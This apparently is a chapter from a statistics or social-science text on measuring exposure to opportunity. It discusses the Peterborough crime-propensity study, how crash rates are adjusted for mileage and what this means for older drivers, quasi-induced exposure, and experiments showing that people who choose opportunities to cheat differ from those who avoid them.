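Observers are expensive, so researchers often ask parents and teachers to describe a child instead. *Whose School Is Safe?*, a study of school safety across 63 education systems, cites an early finding by Achenbach and colleagues that such reports had an average correlation of 0.28 between informants in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher, and 0.60 between informants in the same role. Even informants in the same role often differ, so some of the disagreement is ordinary error. But a parent and a teacher also see the child in different places, so their reports may differ even when both are accurate.

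Psychologists studied 123 children, aged 13 on average, at a summer programme for children with behaviour problems. Parents and teachers agreed only modestly on how aggressive or withdrawn a child was overall. They agreed more about the aggression of children who faced a similar pattern of events at home and at school. So parents and teachers disagreed partly because the children had different things to react to in the two settings.

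Parents and teachers still agreed poorly when asked how a child reacted to specific things that peers and adults did, which suggests that the previous explanation is incomplete. The categories may again have been too coarse, since teasing from a younger brother differs from teasing in front of a class. Parents and teachers may also have different standards for what counts as aggressive, which an investigator could test by having both rate the same recordings.

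Some opportunities are visible only to the subject. A teenager who sees an unlocked bicycle, considers taking it and walks on has passed up an opportunity, but a bystander would see only someone walking past. Investigators who can't count these opportunities usually have to measure how much time people spend in places where such opportunities are likely.

### Crime propensity and exposure in Peterborough

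Criminologists took this approach to test *situational action theory*. In this theory, a crime begins with a temptation or a provocation. Whether the person then sees crime as an option depends on their morals and the moral norms of the setting. If these conflict, self-control and deterrence influence the choice. The theory therefore attributes differences in how much crime people commit to their *crime propensity* (weak personal morals and poor self-control) and their exposure to *criminogenic settings*, where people apply the law loosely or seldom enforce it.

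In *Social Disadvantage and Crime*, Wikström and Treiber (2016) scored propensity and opportunity separately for 657 young people from the English city of Peterborough, whom researchers interviewed every year from age 13 to 17. To measure propensity, the researchers asked participants to rate how wrong they thought 16 acts were, from teasing a classmate to breaking into a building to steal, and to respond to eight statements about self-control, such as "I lose my temper pretty easily".

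To measure exposure, the researchers asked participants at each interview where they had been, what they had been doing and who had been with them during every hour of four recent days. This produced 480 hours of records per person. The researchers matched the locations to small areas of about 124 households each, and to a survey asking some 6,000 residents how well neighbours got along and whether they would step in if young people broke rules. An hour counted as exposure if the participant spent it socialising with peers, without an adult guardian or a particular aim, in a city or local centre or in an area where residents exercised little control. The final score combined these hours with a measure of how often the participant's friends broke rules.

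The small areas mattered because earlier studies had usually treated everyone in a neighbourhood of thousands as having the same surroundings. People in Peterborough spent much of their time outside their own neighbourhoods, and the places associated with offending differed between groups. Among the most disadvantaged fifth, offenders spent 141 recorded hours in areas with little control and non-offenders 107, but both spent about the same time in city and local centres. Among the least disadvantaged fifth, offenders spent 31 hours in the centres and non-offenders 17, but both spent about the same time in areas with little control. A study that recorded only one of these kinds of place would have missed the difference in one of the fifths.

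Propensity and exposure together accounted for 55.6% of the variation in the number of crimes participants reported (on a logarithmic scale). Social disadvantage alone accounted for 3.9%, and added nothing once the other two were in the model. The following figures are average crimes per person over five years, pooled from the averages Wikström and Treiber report for five levels of disadvantage. "Low" and "high" mean more than one standard deviation below and above the average, and the number of people is in brackets.

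| | Low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low propensity | 0.3 (35) | 0.9 (64) | no cases |
| Medium propensity | 1.1 (45) | 11.4 (379) | 47.4 (21) |
| High propensity | 16.0 (1) | 40.3 (48) | 126.1 (51) |

Moving from medium to high exposure is associated with 36 more crimes at medium propensity and 86 more at high propensity. Wikström and Treiber regard this kind of interaction as the key to explaining crime. But if the number of crimes is exposure multiplied by a response rate, extra exposure will add more crimes for people with a higher rate, even if the setting has no special effect on them. The proportional increases are about fourfold and threefold, close to the equal ratios that a simple product would give. The increases between low and medium exposure are less alike, about threefold at low propensity and tenfold at medium, but people with low exposure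 reported so few crimes that these ratios are unreliable. A few people also strongly influence the averages, since 27 participants committed nearly half of all the crimes reported.

The propensity and exposure scores are not fully independent of the crimes they are used to predict. A boy who shoplifts with his friends will report that his friends shoplift, which raises his exposure score because of his own crime. Participants also reported crimes from the previous calendar year but gave their moral views at the time of the interview, so someone who had stolen might have come to think stealing less wrong. Both problems would make propensity and exposure look like better predictors of crime than they are. Measuring exposure only by hours spent in criminogenic settings would avoid the first problem, and comparing each year's moral views with the next year's crimes would reduce the second.

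The empty cell in the table is a harder problem. No participant combined low propensity with high exposure, and only one combined high propensity with low exposure. Young people with strong morals and good self-control may avoid the settings that count as exposure, or their parents may keep them away, or time spent there may weaken their morals. Whatever the reason, these records can't show how many crimes low-propensity young people would commit if they spent as much time in those settings as the others did.

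## Adjusting counts for exposure

When a record shows how much exposure each subject had, the obvious adjustment is to divide the count by that exposure. Road-safety researchers have long divided crashes by distance driven, and they still disagree about what the resulting rates mean.

Suppose driver 1 covers 3,000 km a year and can expect 0.03 crashes, while driver 2 covers 20,000 km and can expect 0.08. Driver 2 crashes more often per year, but driver 1 has 10 crashes per million km and driver 2 has only 4. Whether driver 1 is the worse driver depends on what else differs between them.

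### Offsets and exponents

In most years both drivers will have no crash at all, so analysts pool the records of many drivers in a Poisson model:

log E(N) = log m + a + bx

Here m is the distance driven, x is a characteristic such as age, and the analyst estimates a and b from the data. The term log m is an *offset*, meaning the analyst fixes its coefficient at 1 instead of estimating it. Taking exponentials gives E(N) = m × e^(a + bx), so doubling the distance doubles the expected crashes. The model accounts for how much driving each record covers, which dividing each driver's count by distance does not. No crashes in 3,000 km and none in 300,000 km both give a rate of zero, but the second is much better evidence of a safe driver.

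The offset assumes that every kilometre carries the same risk for a given driver. Suppose both drivers have 12 crashes per million km in towns and 2 on motorways. Driver 1 does 80% of her driving in towns, so her overall rate is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. Driver 2 does 20% of his in towns, so his is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The whole gap comes from the road mix, and both would have a rate of 7 if they split their driving equally between towns and motorways.

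An analyst without a record of the roads can relax the assumption by estimating the coefficient of log m:

log E(N) = α log m + a + bx, or E(N) = m^α × e^(a + bx)

An exponent α of 1 restores the offset, and an α of 0 means distance makes no difference. Our two drivers look equal when α is log(0.08/0.03) ÷ log(20,000/3,000), or about 0.52.

Exponents estimated from real drivers can be lower still. Maycock, Lockwood and Lester (1991), in *The accident liability of car drivers*, used a postal survey of just over 18,500 British drivers, who reported their accidents over the previous three years, or since passing the test if they were young. Men in the highest mileage band drove about 28 times as far as men in the lowest, but had only just over twice as many accidents. The fitted exponent was 0.279, so doubling a driver's distance would add only about 21% to the expected number of accidents.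 (They kept true offsets for the length of the reporting period and for forgetting, since drivers seemed to forget about 30% of their accidents each year.)

The choice of exponent can reverse a comparison. Among drivers in their thirties, men reported more accidents a year than women (0.092 versus 0.073) but fewer per million miles (7.2 versus 13.5), because the women drove less than half as far. When Maycock and colleagues used their exponent to compare men and women over 30 with the same mileage, women had about 10% fewer accidents than men.

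### What an exponent can't separate

Now suppose the two drivers use the same mix of roads, but driver 1 is worse, with 10 crashes per million km on every road against driver 2's 4. The expected counts are still 0.03 and 0.08, so an exponent of 0.52 again equalises them. An analyst who adjusts with it will conclude that the drivers are equally safe, which was correct when road mix caused the gap in crashes per km but is now wrong by a factor of 2.5. The analyst can't distinguish the two cases using only data on distances and crashes across people.

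*If you double your mileage do you double your accident risk* lists four reasons why accidents may rise so slowly with mileage. High-mileage drivers may use safer roads, practice may make them better drivers, poor drivers may avoid driving, and people who drive a lot may take extra care to offset the risk. The first is a difference in the kind of exposure, but the third is a difference in the drivers themselves, so adjusting it away removes part of what the investigator wanted to measure.

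The British survey provides some evidence on the first two. Maycock and colleagues asked people what share of their driving they did in built-up areas, on rural roads and on motorways. Assuming that accidents were proportional to distance on each type of road, they estimated 2,370 accidents per 100 million km in built-up areas, 1,120 on rural roads and 420 on motorways. Men in the lowest mileage band did 55% of their driving in built-up areas and 14% on motorways, compared with 40% and 33% in the highest band. At those accident rates, the difference in roads would lower the rate per mile by about 19% from the lowest band to the highest, but the actual rate fell by 92%. Adding road type to the model also left the exponent almost unchanged. The three categories are broad, since a city centre and a quiet suburb both count as built-up, but road mix seems to explain little of the pattern in this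 survey.

Practice may explain more, because people who drive a lot gain experience faster, which partly offsets their extra exposure. When Maycock and colleagues measured experience by a rough estimate of total miles driven, instead of years since the driving test, the exponent rose.

### Lasting differences between drivers

Two people of the same age who drive the same distance on the same roads may still differ in skill or caution. To represent lasting differences that the other variables miss, the analyst adds a term to the model for each person, u, called a *random effect*. This also prevents the analyst from treating five years of one driver's record as records of five unrelated drivers, which would make the results look more precise than they are.

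The gamma model of accident proneness, with distance m in place of time, estimates the crash rate of a driver with n crashes as (r + n)/(c + m). If r is 1 and c is 0.2 million km, the average rate is 5 crashes per million km. Someone who crashes once in 3,000 km has a raw rate of 333 per million km, but an estimated rate of 2/0.203, or about 10. Someone who covers the same distance without a crash has an estimated rate of 4.9 instead of zero. Both estimates stay close to the average because 3,000 km of driving provides so little evidence. A driver with one crash in 200,000 km has an estimated rate of 5, the same as the raw rate.

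The usual version of this model assumes that the personal term is unrelated to exposure. If poor drivers avoid driving, this is false, and the model will attribute some of their higher risk to their low mileage. Comparing each person with themselves avoids the assumption. Let a driver's expected crashes be λm₁^α in one year and λm₂^α in the next, where λ includes everything lasting about the driver. If the driver had exactly one crash in the two years, the probability that it fell in the second is

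λm₂^α / (λm₁^α + λm₂^α) = m₂^α / (m₁^α + m₂^α)

The λ cancels, so stable skill can't affect the answer. Of 300 such people who each drove 10,000 km in the first year and 20,000 km in the second, we would expect about 200 to have crashed in the second year if α is 1, and about 176 if α is 0.5.

Variation within a person can also separate the two explanations of our drivers' rates, if someone records which roads they use. Suppose driver 1 takes a job that gives her driver 2's distance and mix of roads. She can then expect 0.08 crashes a year if road mix caused the gap, or 0.20 if she is the worse driver. Without a record of the roads, an exponent below 1 within a person might only reflect extra kilometres on motorways. Changes in the person can also confound the comparison, because an illness might make someone drive both less and worse in the same year.

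This comparison isn't possible with the British survey because respondents reported their mileage for the latest year only. When Maycock and colleagues studied forgetting, they assumed the same mileage for earlier years.

### The dispute over older drivers

These problems matter for policy because crashes per kilometre rise sharply in old age, and many governments require older people to pass extra tests to keep their licences. Older people also drive less than most, so errors in estimating the risk of low-mileage drivers affect them in particular.

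In *Accidents, mileage, and the exaggeration of risk*, Janke (1991) argued that accidents per mile exaggerate the danger from low-mileage groups, including teenagers and the elderly. Even equally competent drivers would have different accident rates per mile, because people who drive little do much of their driving on congested city streets, while those who drive a lot do more of theirs on motorways. Janke noted 2.75 times as many crashes per mile off motorways as on them. Later researchers called the problem *low-mileage bias*.

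Hakamies-Blomqvist, Raitanen and O'Neill (2002), in *Driver ageing does not cause higher accident rates per km*, tested the idea with Finnish survey data on 1,559 drivers aged 65 and over and 310 aged 26 to 40. Both groups had about 0.1 accidents per driver. The older group had 10.8 accidents per million km and the younger 8.3, a difference that chance could explain. Among people who drove similar distances, they found no evidence that risk rose with age. In both groups, the rate per kilometre fell as distance increased. But at about 0.1 accidents per driver, the younger group had only about 31 accidents in total, before grouping drivers by distance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of age.

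*A re-assessment of older drivers as a road safety risk* (Langford, Koppel and colleagues, 2006) describes a much larger Dutch survey of 47,502 drivers. Most drivers aged 75 and over were safer than younger people who drove the same distance. The exception was the low-mileage group, just over a tenth of the older drivers. Their crash rate rose at the oldest ages, but the increase was not statistically significant. Langford and colleagues then studied New Zealanders aged 80 or about to turn 80, who reported their weekly driving and any crashes in the past two years.

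| Distance per week | Drivers | Crashed in two years | Crashes per 10 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km or less | 110 | 11.8% | 568 |
| 21–50 km | 284 | 10.2% | 281 |
| 51–100 km | 301 | 12.0% | 153 |
| 101–200 km | 132 | 12.1% | 78 |
| More than 200 km | 69 | 15.9% | 61 |

The last column falls by a factor of about nine, but the share of people who crashed hardly changes. Almost all of the fall comes from dividing similar numbers of crashes by very different distances. The exponent estimated from the top and bottom rows is about 0.12. It would be surprising if driving twelve times as far added so little danger. Misreported distances are one possible explanation.

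#### Errors in reported distance

Staplin, Gish and Joyce raised this objection in 2008. They found that older people who reported very low distances had usually driven further, according to their odometers, and those who reported very high distances had usually driven less. Someone who drives 6,000 km but reports 2,500 appears to have 2.4 times their true crash rate per kilometre. Such errors can create a low-mileage bias even when crashes are exactly proportional to distance. If random errors in the logarithm of distance vary as much as the true values do, the estimated exponent relating crashes to distance will be about 0.5 when the true exponent is 1.

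Porter, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Older driver estimates of driving exposure compared to in-vehicle data*, compared drivers' estimates of how far they had driven with a year of data from devices that recorded their cars' speed. The 159 drivers, all Canadians aged 70 and over, chose one of eight distance categories, and 45.3% chose the wrong one. Those who wrongly chose the lowest category, up to 5,000 km, had all driven further, and those who wrongly chose a category above 20,000 km had all driven less. The first result was inevitable because there was no lower category, but such underestimates still inflate the crash rates of people who report low distances. The errors might have been larger in a wider sample, because the study excluded people who drove more than one vehicle.

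When researchers reanalyzed data from one of the early studies using odometer readings, the low-mileage bias was smaller but persisted. A later study tracked 802 Americans aged 65 and over during their ordinary driving. They had 163 crashes and were at fault in 123. Those who drove less than about 3,000 miles a year, a quarter of the sample, had a significantly higher crash rate per mile. The pattern held for men and women, and for drivers under and over 75. Misreported distance therefore accounts for some of the bias, but probably not all of it.

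#### Roads or fitness

Two explanations remain for why older people who drive little have higher rates. They may use more dangerous roads, or they may be less fit to drive and have cut down for that reason. Researchers following drivers aged 70 and over in Canada, Australia and New Zealand compared 180 who reported driving up to 5,000 km a year with 308 who reported at least 15,000. The low-mileage drivers were 1.5 times as likely to fall in the lowest-scoring group on a test of reaction time, and 1.4 times as likely on a test of eyesight. They also did worse on several cognitive tests and felt less comfortable in many traffic situations. They were older on average, but the pattern held among those aged 70 to 74. These data fit the idea that less fit drivers choose to drive less, though they don't show why anyone cut down.

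If so, comparing old and young people who drive the same distance has a serious flaw. A 78-year-old may drive little because her eyesight is failing, and a 35-year-old because he lives near his office. Distance then partly mediates the effect of declining fitness on crashes, so matching on it can hide some of the effect of age. The comparison shows whether older drivers are more dangerous than others who drive as far, not how dangerous they are per kilometre as a group. *Characteristics and risks of drivers with low annual distance driven* (2005), a New Zealand analysis, attributes the higher risk of low-mileage older drivers to their mostly urban trips. It concludes, however, that the overall rate per kilometre doesn't overstate the risk of older drivers as a group, because those who drive more keep their risk low.

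Low-mileage drivers don't always do a larger share of their driving in towns. In *Are rural older drivers subject to low‐mileage bias?*, GPS records from 60 rural drivers aged 54 to 92 showed that those who reported more driving did a larger share of it on urban streets. In this group, road mix would tend to raise the per-mile crash rates of the high-mileage drivers instead.

Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, tried to allow for road type without recording it. They reasoned that city driving involves short trips and many minutes per mile, and defined

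risk-exposure density = (time ÷ distance) × number of trips

They combined American records of drivers killed in one-car and two-car crashes from 2002 to 2012 with national travel surveys. The table gives the risk for drivers aged 70 and over relative to those aged 60 to 69, using different measures of exposure.

| Exposure measured by | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Time | 1.44 | 1.64 |
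| Trips | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Risk-exposure density | 1.09 | 1.22 |

The effect of age almost disappears on the last measure, but the formula makes the strong assumption that doubling the length of every trip at the same speed leaves exposure unchanged, because time and distance both double. The measure also treats slow driving as evidence of dangerous roads, though older people may drive more slowly on any road. The table shows how much the result depends on the denominator, but it doesn't show which denominator is right.

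Counting deaths adds another bias, because an older person is more likely to die in a given crash. *Older drivers*, Cox's summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, with figures up to 2023, reports that fatal crashes per mile still start to rise at about age 70. The main reason is this fragility rather than more frequent crashes, and city driving may inflate the rate further. But insurance claims for property damage, which don't depend on fragility, also rise after about 70, even though they are counted per insured vehicle and older people generally drive less. That is hard to explain unless some older drivers become more dangerous.

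Following people forward in time avoids relying on their memory of crashes. Tian, Freed and Ross (2019), in *Baseline driving mileage predicts state-reported crashes across 5 years*, used state records of at-fault crashes for 519 healthy Americans aged 65 to 90. About 12% crashed within five years. The high-mileage group had more crashes than the low-mileage group, but the medium group did not differ significantly from the low one. These are crash counts, not rates per mile, so they don't contradict the low-mileage bias.

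The evidence supports Janke's warning that a high crash rate per mile does not prove poor driving. It gives weaker support to the claim that ageing adds no risk, particularly for people who have already cut back on driving. A licensing agency also needs to know how many crashes each driver causes. In the New Zealand table, people who drove 20 km a week or less had almost four times the crash rate per kilometre of those who drove 51 to 100 km, but were no more likely to crash over two years. Taking away their licences would prevent about as many crashes per person as taking away the licences of the group that drove more.

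### Using drivers who were not at fault

*Accidents, mileage, and the exaggeration of risk* proposed to remedy this by inferring exposure from the crashes themselves. In this method, now called *quasi-induced exposure*, researchers take two-vehicle crashes in which only one driver was at fault and treat the other driver as a random draw from the traffic. The method needs no mileage survey, so it is useful in countries such as Spain that don't routinely carry one out, as *Driver Liability Assessment in Vehicle Collisions in Spain* points out.

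The measure of a group's tendency to cause crashes, set out in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, is

involvement ratio = group's share of at-fault drivers ÷ group's share of not-at-fault drivers

A ratio above 1 means that the group causes more crashes than its presence in the traffic would predict.

In the earlier example, suppose there are 100,000 people like driver 1 and 100,000 like driver 2, and that their crash rates refer to two-car crashes they cause. The first group causes 3,000 crashes a year and the second 8,000. If the drivers are equally skilled but use different roads, 7,680 of these crashes happen in towns and 3,320 on motorways. The first group does 37.5% of the town driving and 3.6% of the motorway driving, so its members are the innocent party in 2,880 town crashes and 120 motorway crashes. The total is 3,000,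 the same as the number they cause, so the involvement ratio is 1.

If instead everyone uses the same roads and the first group drives worse, that group makes up 13% of the traffic on every road. Its members are the innocent party in only about 1,435 of the 11,000 crashes, and their involvement ratio is 2.09. The second group's ratio is 0.84, so the first group is 2.5 times as likely to cause a crash per kilometre. The method recovers the difference in driving that could not be seen from the exponent, and it does so without records of how far or where anyone drove.

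The method adjusts for exposure correctly only if innocent drivers are a random sample of the traffic. They may not be, because an alert driver can brake or swerve to avoid someone else's mistake. If slower reactions made older people 1.5 times as likely to be hit, they would appear to do more of the driving than they do, and their involvement ratio would be a third too low. The officer who assigns fault may also be more likely to blame an older driver, which would bias the ratio upwards. Single-vehicle crashes have no innocent driver, so the method can't measure exposure to them without using the estimate from two-car crashes.

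Researchers check the assumption by comparing innocent drivers in two-vehicle and three-vehicle crashes, on the theory that a third vehicle is even more likely to be there by chance. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* describes this check with 90,467 two-vehicle crashes and 9,295 three-vehicle crashes from 1991 to 2016. A difference between the two sets of innocent drivers would cast doubt on the assumption, but similar sets don't prove that either is random. If drivers with slow reactions are easier to hit in both kinds of crash, they will be over-represented in both sets.

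## Assigning opportunities by experiment

Quasi-induced exposure relies on chance to distribute opportunities fairly, whereas an experimenter can assign them directly. But the experiment then does not show which opportunities subjects would have sought, so some designs let subjects make part of the choice.

The simplest design gives everyone the same opportunity, as when the auditor gives Ana and Ben the same bundle of receipts. This measures their conditional tendency for that bundle, but not how they would treat other kinds of receipts.

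The *strategy method* covers more kinds of opportunity. The experimenter describes every situation that could arise, asks each subject to commit to a response in each, and then carries out one of those responses for real money. Ana might state what she would claim for a taxi ride with a receipt, without one, and without one while her manager is away. Her answers supply all her p's in the identity for the expected count, even for situations she normally avoids, and the investigator can combine them with any m's. However, she answers calmly and in advance, and may act differently at the end of a long trip. Listing the situations together also makes the purpose of the experiment obvious, so the method is better suited to studying prices and offers than behaviour people would rather hide.

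In a *mixed design*, the experimenter randomly divides the subjects into two groups, assigns one to the opportunity and lets the other choose whether to take it. In a *preference-first design*, everyone states a preference, and a lottery then determines who gets the opportunity. Both designs can show how people who want an opportunity differ from people who avoid it. The experimenter observes both kinds of people directly in the preference-first design, but has to infer the avoiders' behavior by subtraction in the mixed design.

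### Working out what the avoiders would have done

Suppose that 40% of the people assigned to a task that permits cheating do cheat. In the free-choice group, half choose that task and 60% of those cheat. Because chance formed the groups, about half of the assigned people would also have chosen the task. If 60% of them cheat, they contribute 30 of the 40 percentage points. The other 10 points must come from the half who would have avoided the task, so 20% of them cheat. In general, if a share s of the free-choice group chooses the task,

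rate among avoiders = (rate among assigned − s × rate among choosers) / (1 − s)

which here is (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.2.

The choosers are therefore three times as likely to cheat as the avoiders. Comparing the choosers with the assigned group would give a ratio of only 1.5, because half of the assigned group would also have been choosers.

The calculation assumes that choosing does not itself change behaviour. But someone who picked the task might feel committed to making money from it, and someone who had no say might cheat out of resentment. If choosing had raised the choosers' rate from 50% to 60%, the avoiders' true rate would be 30% instead of 20%. Such a failure is occasionally detectable. If 80% of the free-choice group had chosen the task and 60% of those had cheated, the calculation would attribute 48 percentage points of the assigned group's cheating rate to would-be choosers.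 That rate is only 40%, so the avoiders' calculated rate would be negative. In a large sample, that would mean the assumption was wrong.

Subtraction also magnifies chance errors. With 200 people in each group, the 95% interval for the avoiders' 20% runs from about 2% to 38%. If the experimenter had asked the 200 assigned people for their preferences beforehand, about 100 would be known avoiders, and the interval would shrink to between 12% and 28%. But people have a reason to state their preferences truthfully only if doing so improves their chances of getting what they want. Asking beforehand also requires assuming that overruling people's wishes doesn't change how they behave.

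### Experiments on choosing to cheat

*Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (Houdek, Bahník and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with 2,124 people, two of which used a mixed design. In the first two experiments, participants predicted whether a die would land on an odd or even number and earned money for correct predictions. In one version, they entered each prediction before the roll. In the other, they made it only in their heads and said afterwards whether they had been right, so they could lie without being found out. A group that reports more correct predictions than chance allows must still include some liars. Everyone played one round of each version before the rounds that involved a choice.

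In the first experiment, 622 Czech and Chinese participants predicted ten rolls per round, so honest players would average 5 correct predictions. In the third round, the experimenters assigned some people to a version and let others pick a version or leave it to chance. About 30% of those with a choice picked the version that allowed cheating. They reported an average of 7.33 correct predictions, compared with 6.07 among people assigned to the same version. They had also reported more than the others in the earlier compulsory round, 6.56 against about 5.5, so people already inclined to cheat were choosing the version that allowed it.

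Houdek and colleagues interpret the choosers' rise from 6.56 to 7.33 as a sign that having a choice made them cheat more, which would violate the assumption behind the mixed calculation. The assigned group's average hardly changed, from 5.89 to 6.07. But about 30% of that group would presumably have chosen the same version. If practice alone had raised those people's average by the same 0.77, the whole group's average would have risen by about 0.23, close to the actual rise of 0.18. Practice could therefore explain the escalation as well as choice does. There was no such escalation in the second experiment.

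In that experiment, 501 Czech participants played rounds of twelve rolls and twice chose which version to play, once when both were free and once when the version that allowed cheating cost 25 crowns, or about a dollar. The fee reduced the share who chose that version from 49% to 38% among people making their first choice, and from 67% to 39% among those making their second. People who chose it only when it was free reported 6.8 or 7.8 correct predictions, depending on the round, when chance would give 6. The 144 people who chose it both times reported more than 10, so the fee kept out the people who cheated less.

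The fee also changed how the committed entrants behaved. The same 144 people reported an average of 10.05 correct predictions without the fee and 10.48 with it, and the extra reported predictions earned them about 22 crowns, nearly the whole fee. Comparing average cheating among all entrants with and without the fee would combine this change in behavior with the change in who entered.

The third experiment had 1,001 online participants, who tried to predict two coin tosses for a prize of £1. Honest players would succeed a quarter of the time, and Houdek and colleagues estimated how many players were dishonest from the successes above that rate. When participants had a choice, 45.8% took the version that allowed cheating. An estimated 43.0% of those who chose it were dishonest, compared with 31.6% of those assigned to it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For the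 avoiders, the mixed calculation gives (31.6 − 0.458 × 43.0) / 0.542, or about 22%. This is plausible, since the estimates from the earlier compulsory round were 17% for avoiders and 34% for choosers.

#### Paying to avoid temptation

Konrad, Lohse and Simon combined the strategy method with a preference-first design, in an experiment that the Max Planck Society summarised in *Cheaters drawn to the opportunity to cheat* (2021). Participants began with a free lottery ticket that had a one in six chance of winning 12 euros. For each of 18 prices, they stated whether they would pay to swap it for a ticket with a four in six chance. In one round the true result determined their earnings, while in the other they reported the result and could claim a win even if their ticket had lost. Someone prepared to lie gains little from a better ticket in that second kind of round, so refusing to pay for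 one amounts to choosing an opportunity to lie.

Among people unwilling to pay much for the better ticket, 73% lied after drawing a blank, compared with 22% of those willing to pay. The summary describes the 22% in one place as people caught in the situation against their wishes, and in another as people who lost despite holding the better ticket. The best comparison is between people who held the same bad ticket, which is possible because a lottery gave it to a third of those willing to pay for the better one. Those who chose the bad ticket were more than twice as likely to lie as those who received it against their wishes, a gap of over 40 percentage points.

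In the round where nobody could lie, the eventual liars offered about as much for a better ticket as the honest participants did. Their offers fell only when they could lie, which suggests that they were not simply reluctant to spend money.

#### Changing the opportunity after the choice

Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Selection into Corruption*, tried to separate sorting from temptation by changing the opportunity after people had chosen it. First, 398 students in Bogotá reported 40 private dice rolls for money, which gave a rough measure of their honesty. They then chose between two contracts. One paid mainly for solving sums, and the other paid a flat fee for privately dividing a fund among five charities, using sealed envelopes. In some sessions the fund was toy banknotes, and in others it was real ones that a student could pocket.

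Real banknotes reduced the share of students who chose the charity contract from about 31% to 21%. The share rose by about 6 percentage points among students whose dice totals were implausibly high and fell by 17 among the rest. Of those who chose the contract when the money was real, about 70% kept some of it.

In a third set of sessions, students chose between the contracts expecting to handle toy banknotes. The experimenter then announced that those who had picked the charity contract would handle real ones. Only 9.5% of them kept any, not significantly more than the 4.8% of other students who kept toy ones. Brassiolo and colleagues conclude that sorting drove the theft in their experiment and that temptation added almost nothing.

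Sorting would have to be remarkably strong to explain the whole difference in theft. When the contract openly involved real money, 70% of the 21% who chose it stole, or about 15% of all students. When the money came as a surprise, 9.5% of the 31% who chose it stole, or about 3% of all students. If sorting was the only cause, real money must have drawn at least 12% of all students from sums to the contract and driven away more than two thirds of those who would have taken it with toy money. That is possible, but the announcement itself may have affected behavior. Students who learned about the money only after choosing had less time to consider stealing it, and some may have suspected a test. The surprised group was also small, at about 40 people.

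#### Online workers who reported their own hours

*Honesty of Online Workers* (Vranka, Hudík and colleagues, 2021) found no sorting among 284 people hired for an online task. The researchers assigned a third of the workers to report their own hours and let the rest choose whether to report their hours or have software count them. The software measured everyone's working time, so the researchers could check each report.

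An earlier poster, *Self-Selection and Dishonest Behavior* (2020), reports that 131 of the 186 people with a choice picked automatic counting. Those who reported their own hours overstated them by a median of only 5 minutes, and 38% understated them. People who chose to report their own hours overstated them by about 4 minutes less than people assigned to do so, with a 95% interval from 30 minutes less to 21 minutes more.

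### Why the results differ

The interval for the online workers is wide enough to include a good deal of sorting. If choosers had overstated their hours by 20 minutes more than assigned workers, the experiment could easily have missed it. There was also little dishonesty, and when almost everyone reports honestly, the people who choose an opportunity to cheat can't differ much from those who avoid it.

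The two versions of the die game differed in little except the chance to cheat, and participants had just tried both. But someone choosing how to report working hours may also care about convenience, or dislike software that tracks mouse movements. *Honesty of Online Workers* reports in its abstract that people who scored higher on emotionality were more likely to report their own hours, while those who scored lower on honesty were not. Such reasons weaken any sorting by honesty, as Ana's liking for trains did with the travelling post.

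Participants in a laboratory may also behave as they think the experimenter wants. Houdek warned in 2017 that offering people a choice between a task that allows cheating and one that doesn't can reveal the study's purpose. Some may then treat lying as part of a game, particularly when the money comes only from a research budget. The online workers had an employer who might dispute an inflated bill or decline to hire them again. This could explain why they cheated less, though nobody has tested it by observing the same people in both settings.

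An option's other attractions can even reverse the direction of sorting. In India, as Brassiolo and colleagues note, students who cheated more in a dice task were more interested in public-sector jobs. But Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found that in Denmark more honest people preferred public service. The dishonest Danes cared more about money and favoured better-paid private jobs. In a country with little corruption, a government post offers a dishonest person little extra income to make up for the lower salary. So a finding that dishonest people seek one kind of opportunity doesn't show that they will seek another, which may pay less or carry more risk.

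### Avoiding a request to share

Economists have found similar sorting in experiments on generosity. Many use the *dictator game*, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the 2006 version of *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber report that 74% of people shared when they had to play. In the published version (2012), they report significantly less sharing when people could avoid the game. Some people evidently share when they are in the game but prefer to avoid it, so their total tendency to share is low even though their conditional tendency is high.

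Some people will even pay to avoid having to decide whether to share. Houdek describes an experiment in which people could either divide $10 with someone else or take $9 and leave without the other person learning about the game. A third took the $9, although they could have played and kept all $10.

Changing the price of entry changes who enters. When Lazear and colleagues paid people to enter the sharing game, the total amount shared rose, but entrants shared less on average because the payment attracted the least generous. *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, another version of the work, reports that making sharing costly reduced entry, but the people who entered were more generous. The fee for the die game also reduced entry, and those who still entered were more committed to cheating.

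In a 2012 study, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier varied how easily households could avoid a fundraiser. Fundraisers visited some households without warning. Others first received a flyer announcing the time of the visit, and some flyers included a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. According to Houdek's account, the announcement lowered the share of households that opened the door by 9%, and adding the box lowered it by 23%. With the box, donations fell by 28% to 42%, depending on the charity.

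This is a mixed design, because only randomly chosen households could avoid the request. If the flyer changed who answered the door but not how they responded, at least 28% of the donations from unannounced visits came from households that would have preferred not to be asked. The share would be higher if the flyer also encouraged some keen donors to stay home for the visit. A charity that measured generosity by unannounced visits would overestimate how much it could raise from people who knew it was coming.

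### What assigned opportunities say about a world of choice

Houdek concludes from such evidence that experiments with assigned opportunities have limited relevance wherever people can choose their surroundings. He discusses a well-known experiment in which participants did a mathematical task and some of them destroyed the evidence of their true scores. They cheated only a little, and destroying more of the evidence did not increase their cheating. Houdek asks the reader to imagine a job advertisement stating that employees will receive whatever they ask for and that nobody will check their work. Applicants would probably cheat far more than the participants did.

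The objection applies to the effects of policies as well as to levels of cheating. In the earlier example, 60% of choosers and 20% of avoiders cheat when they do the task. Suppose a warning about honesty halves the avoiders' rate to 10% but has no effect on the choosers. An experiment that assigned everyone to the task would find that the warning reduced cheating from 40% to 35%. A firm that let people choose their tasks would see no improvement, because the warning affects only the avoiders, who would not take that task.

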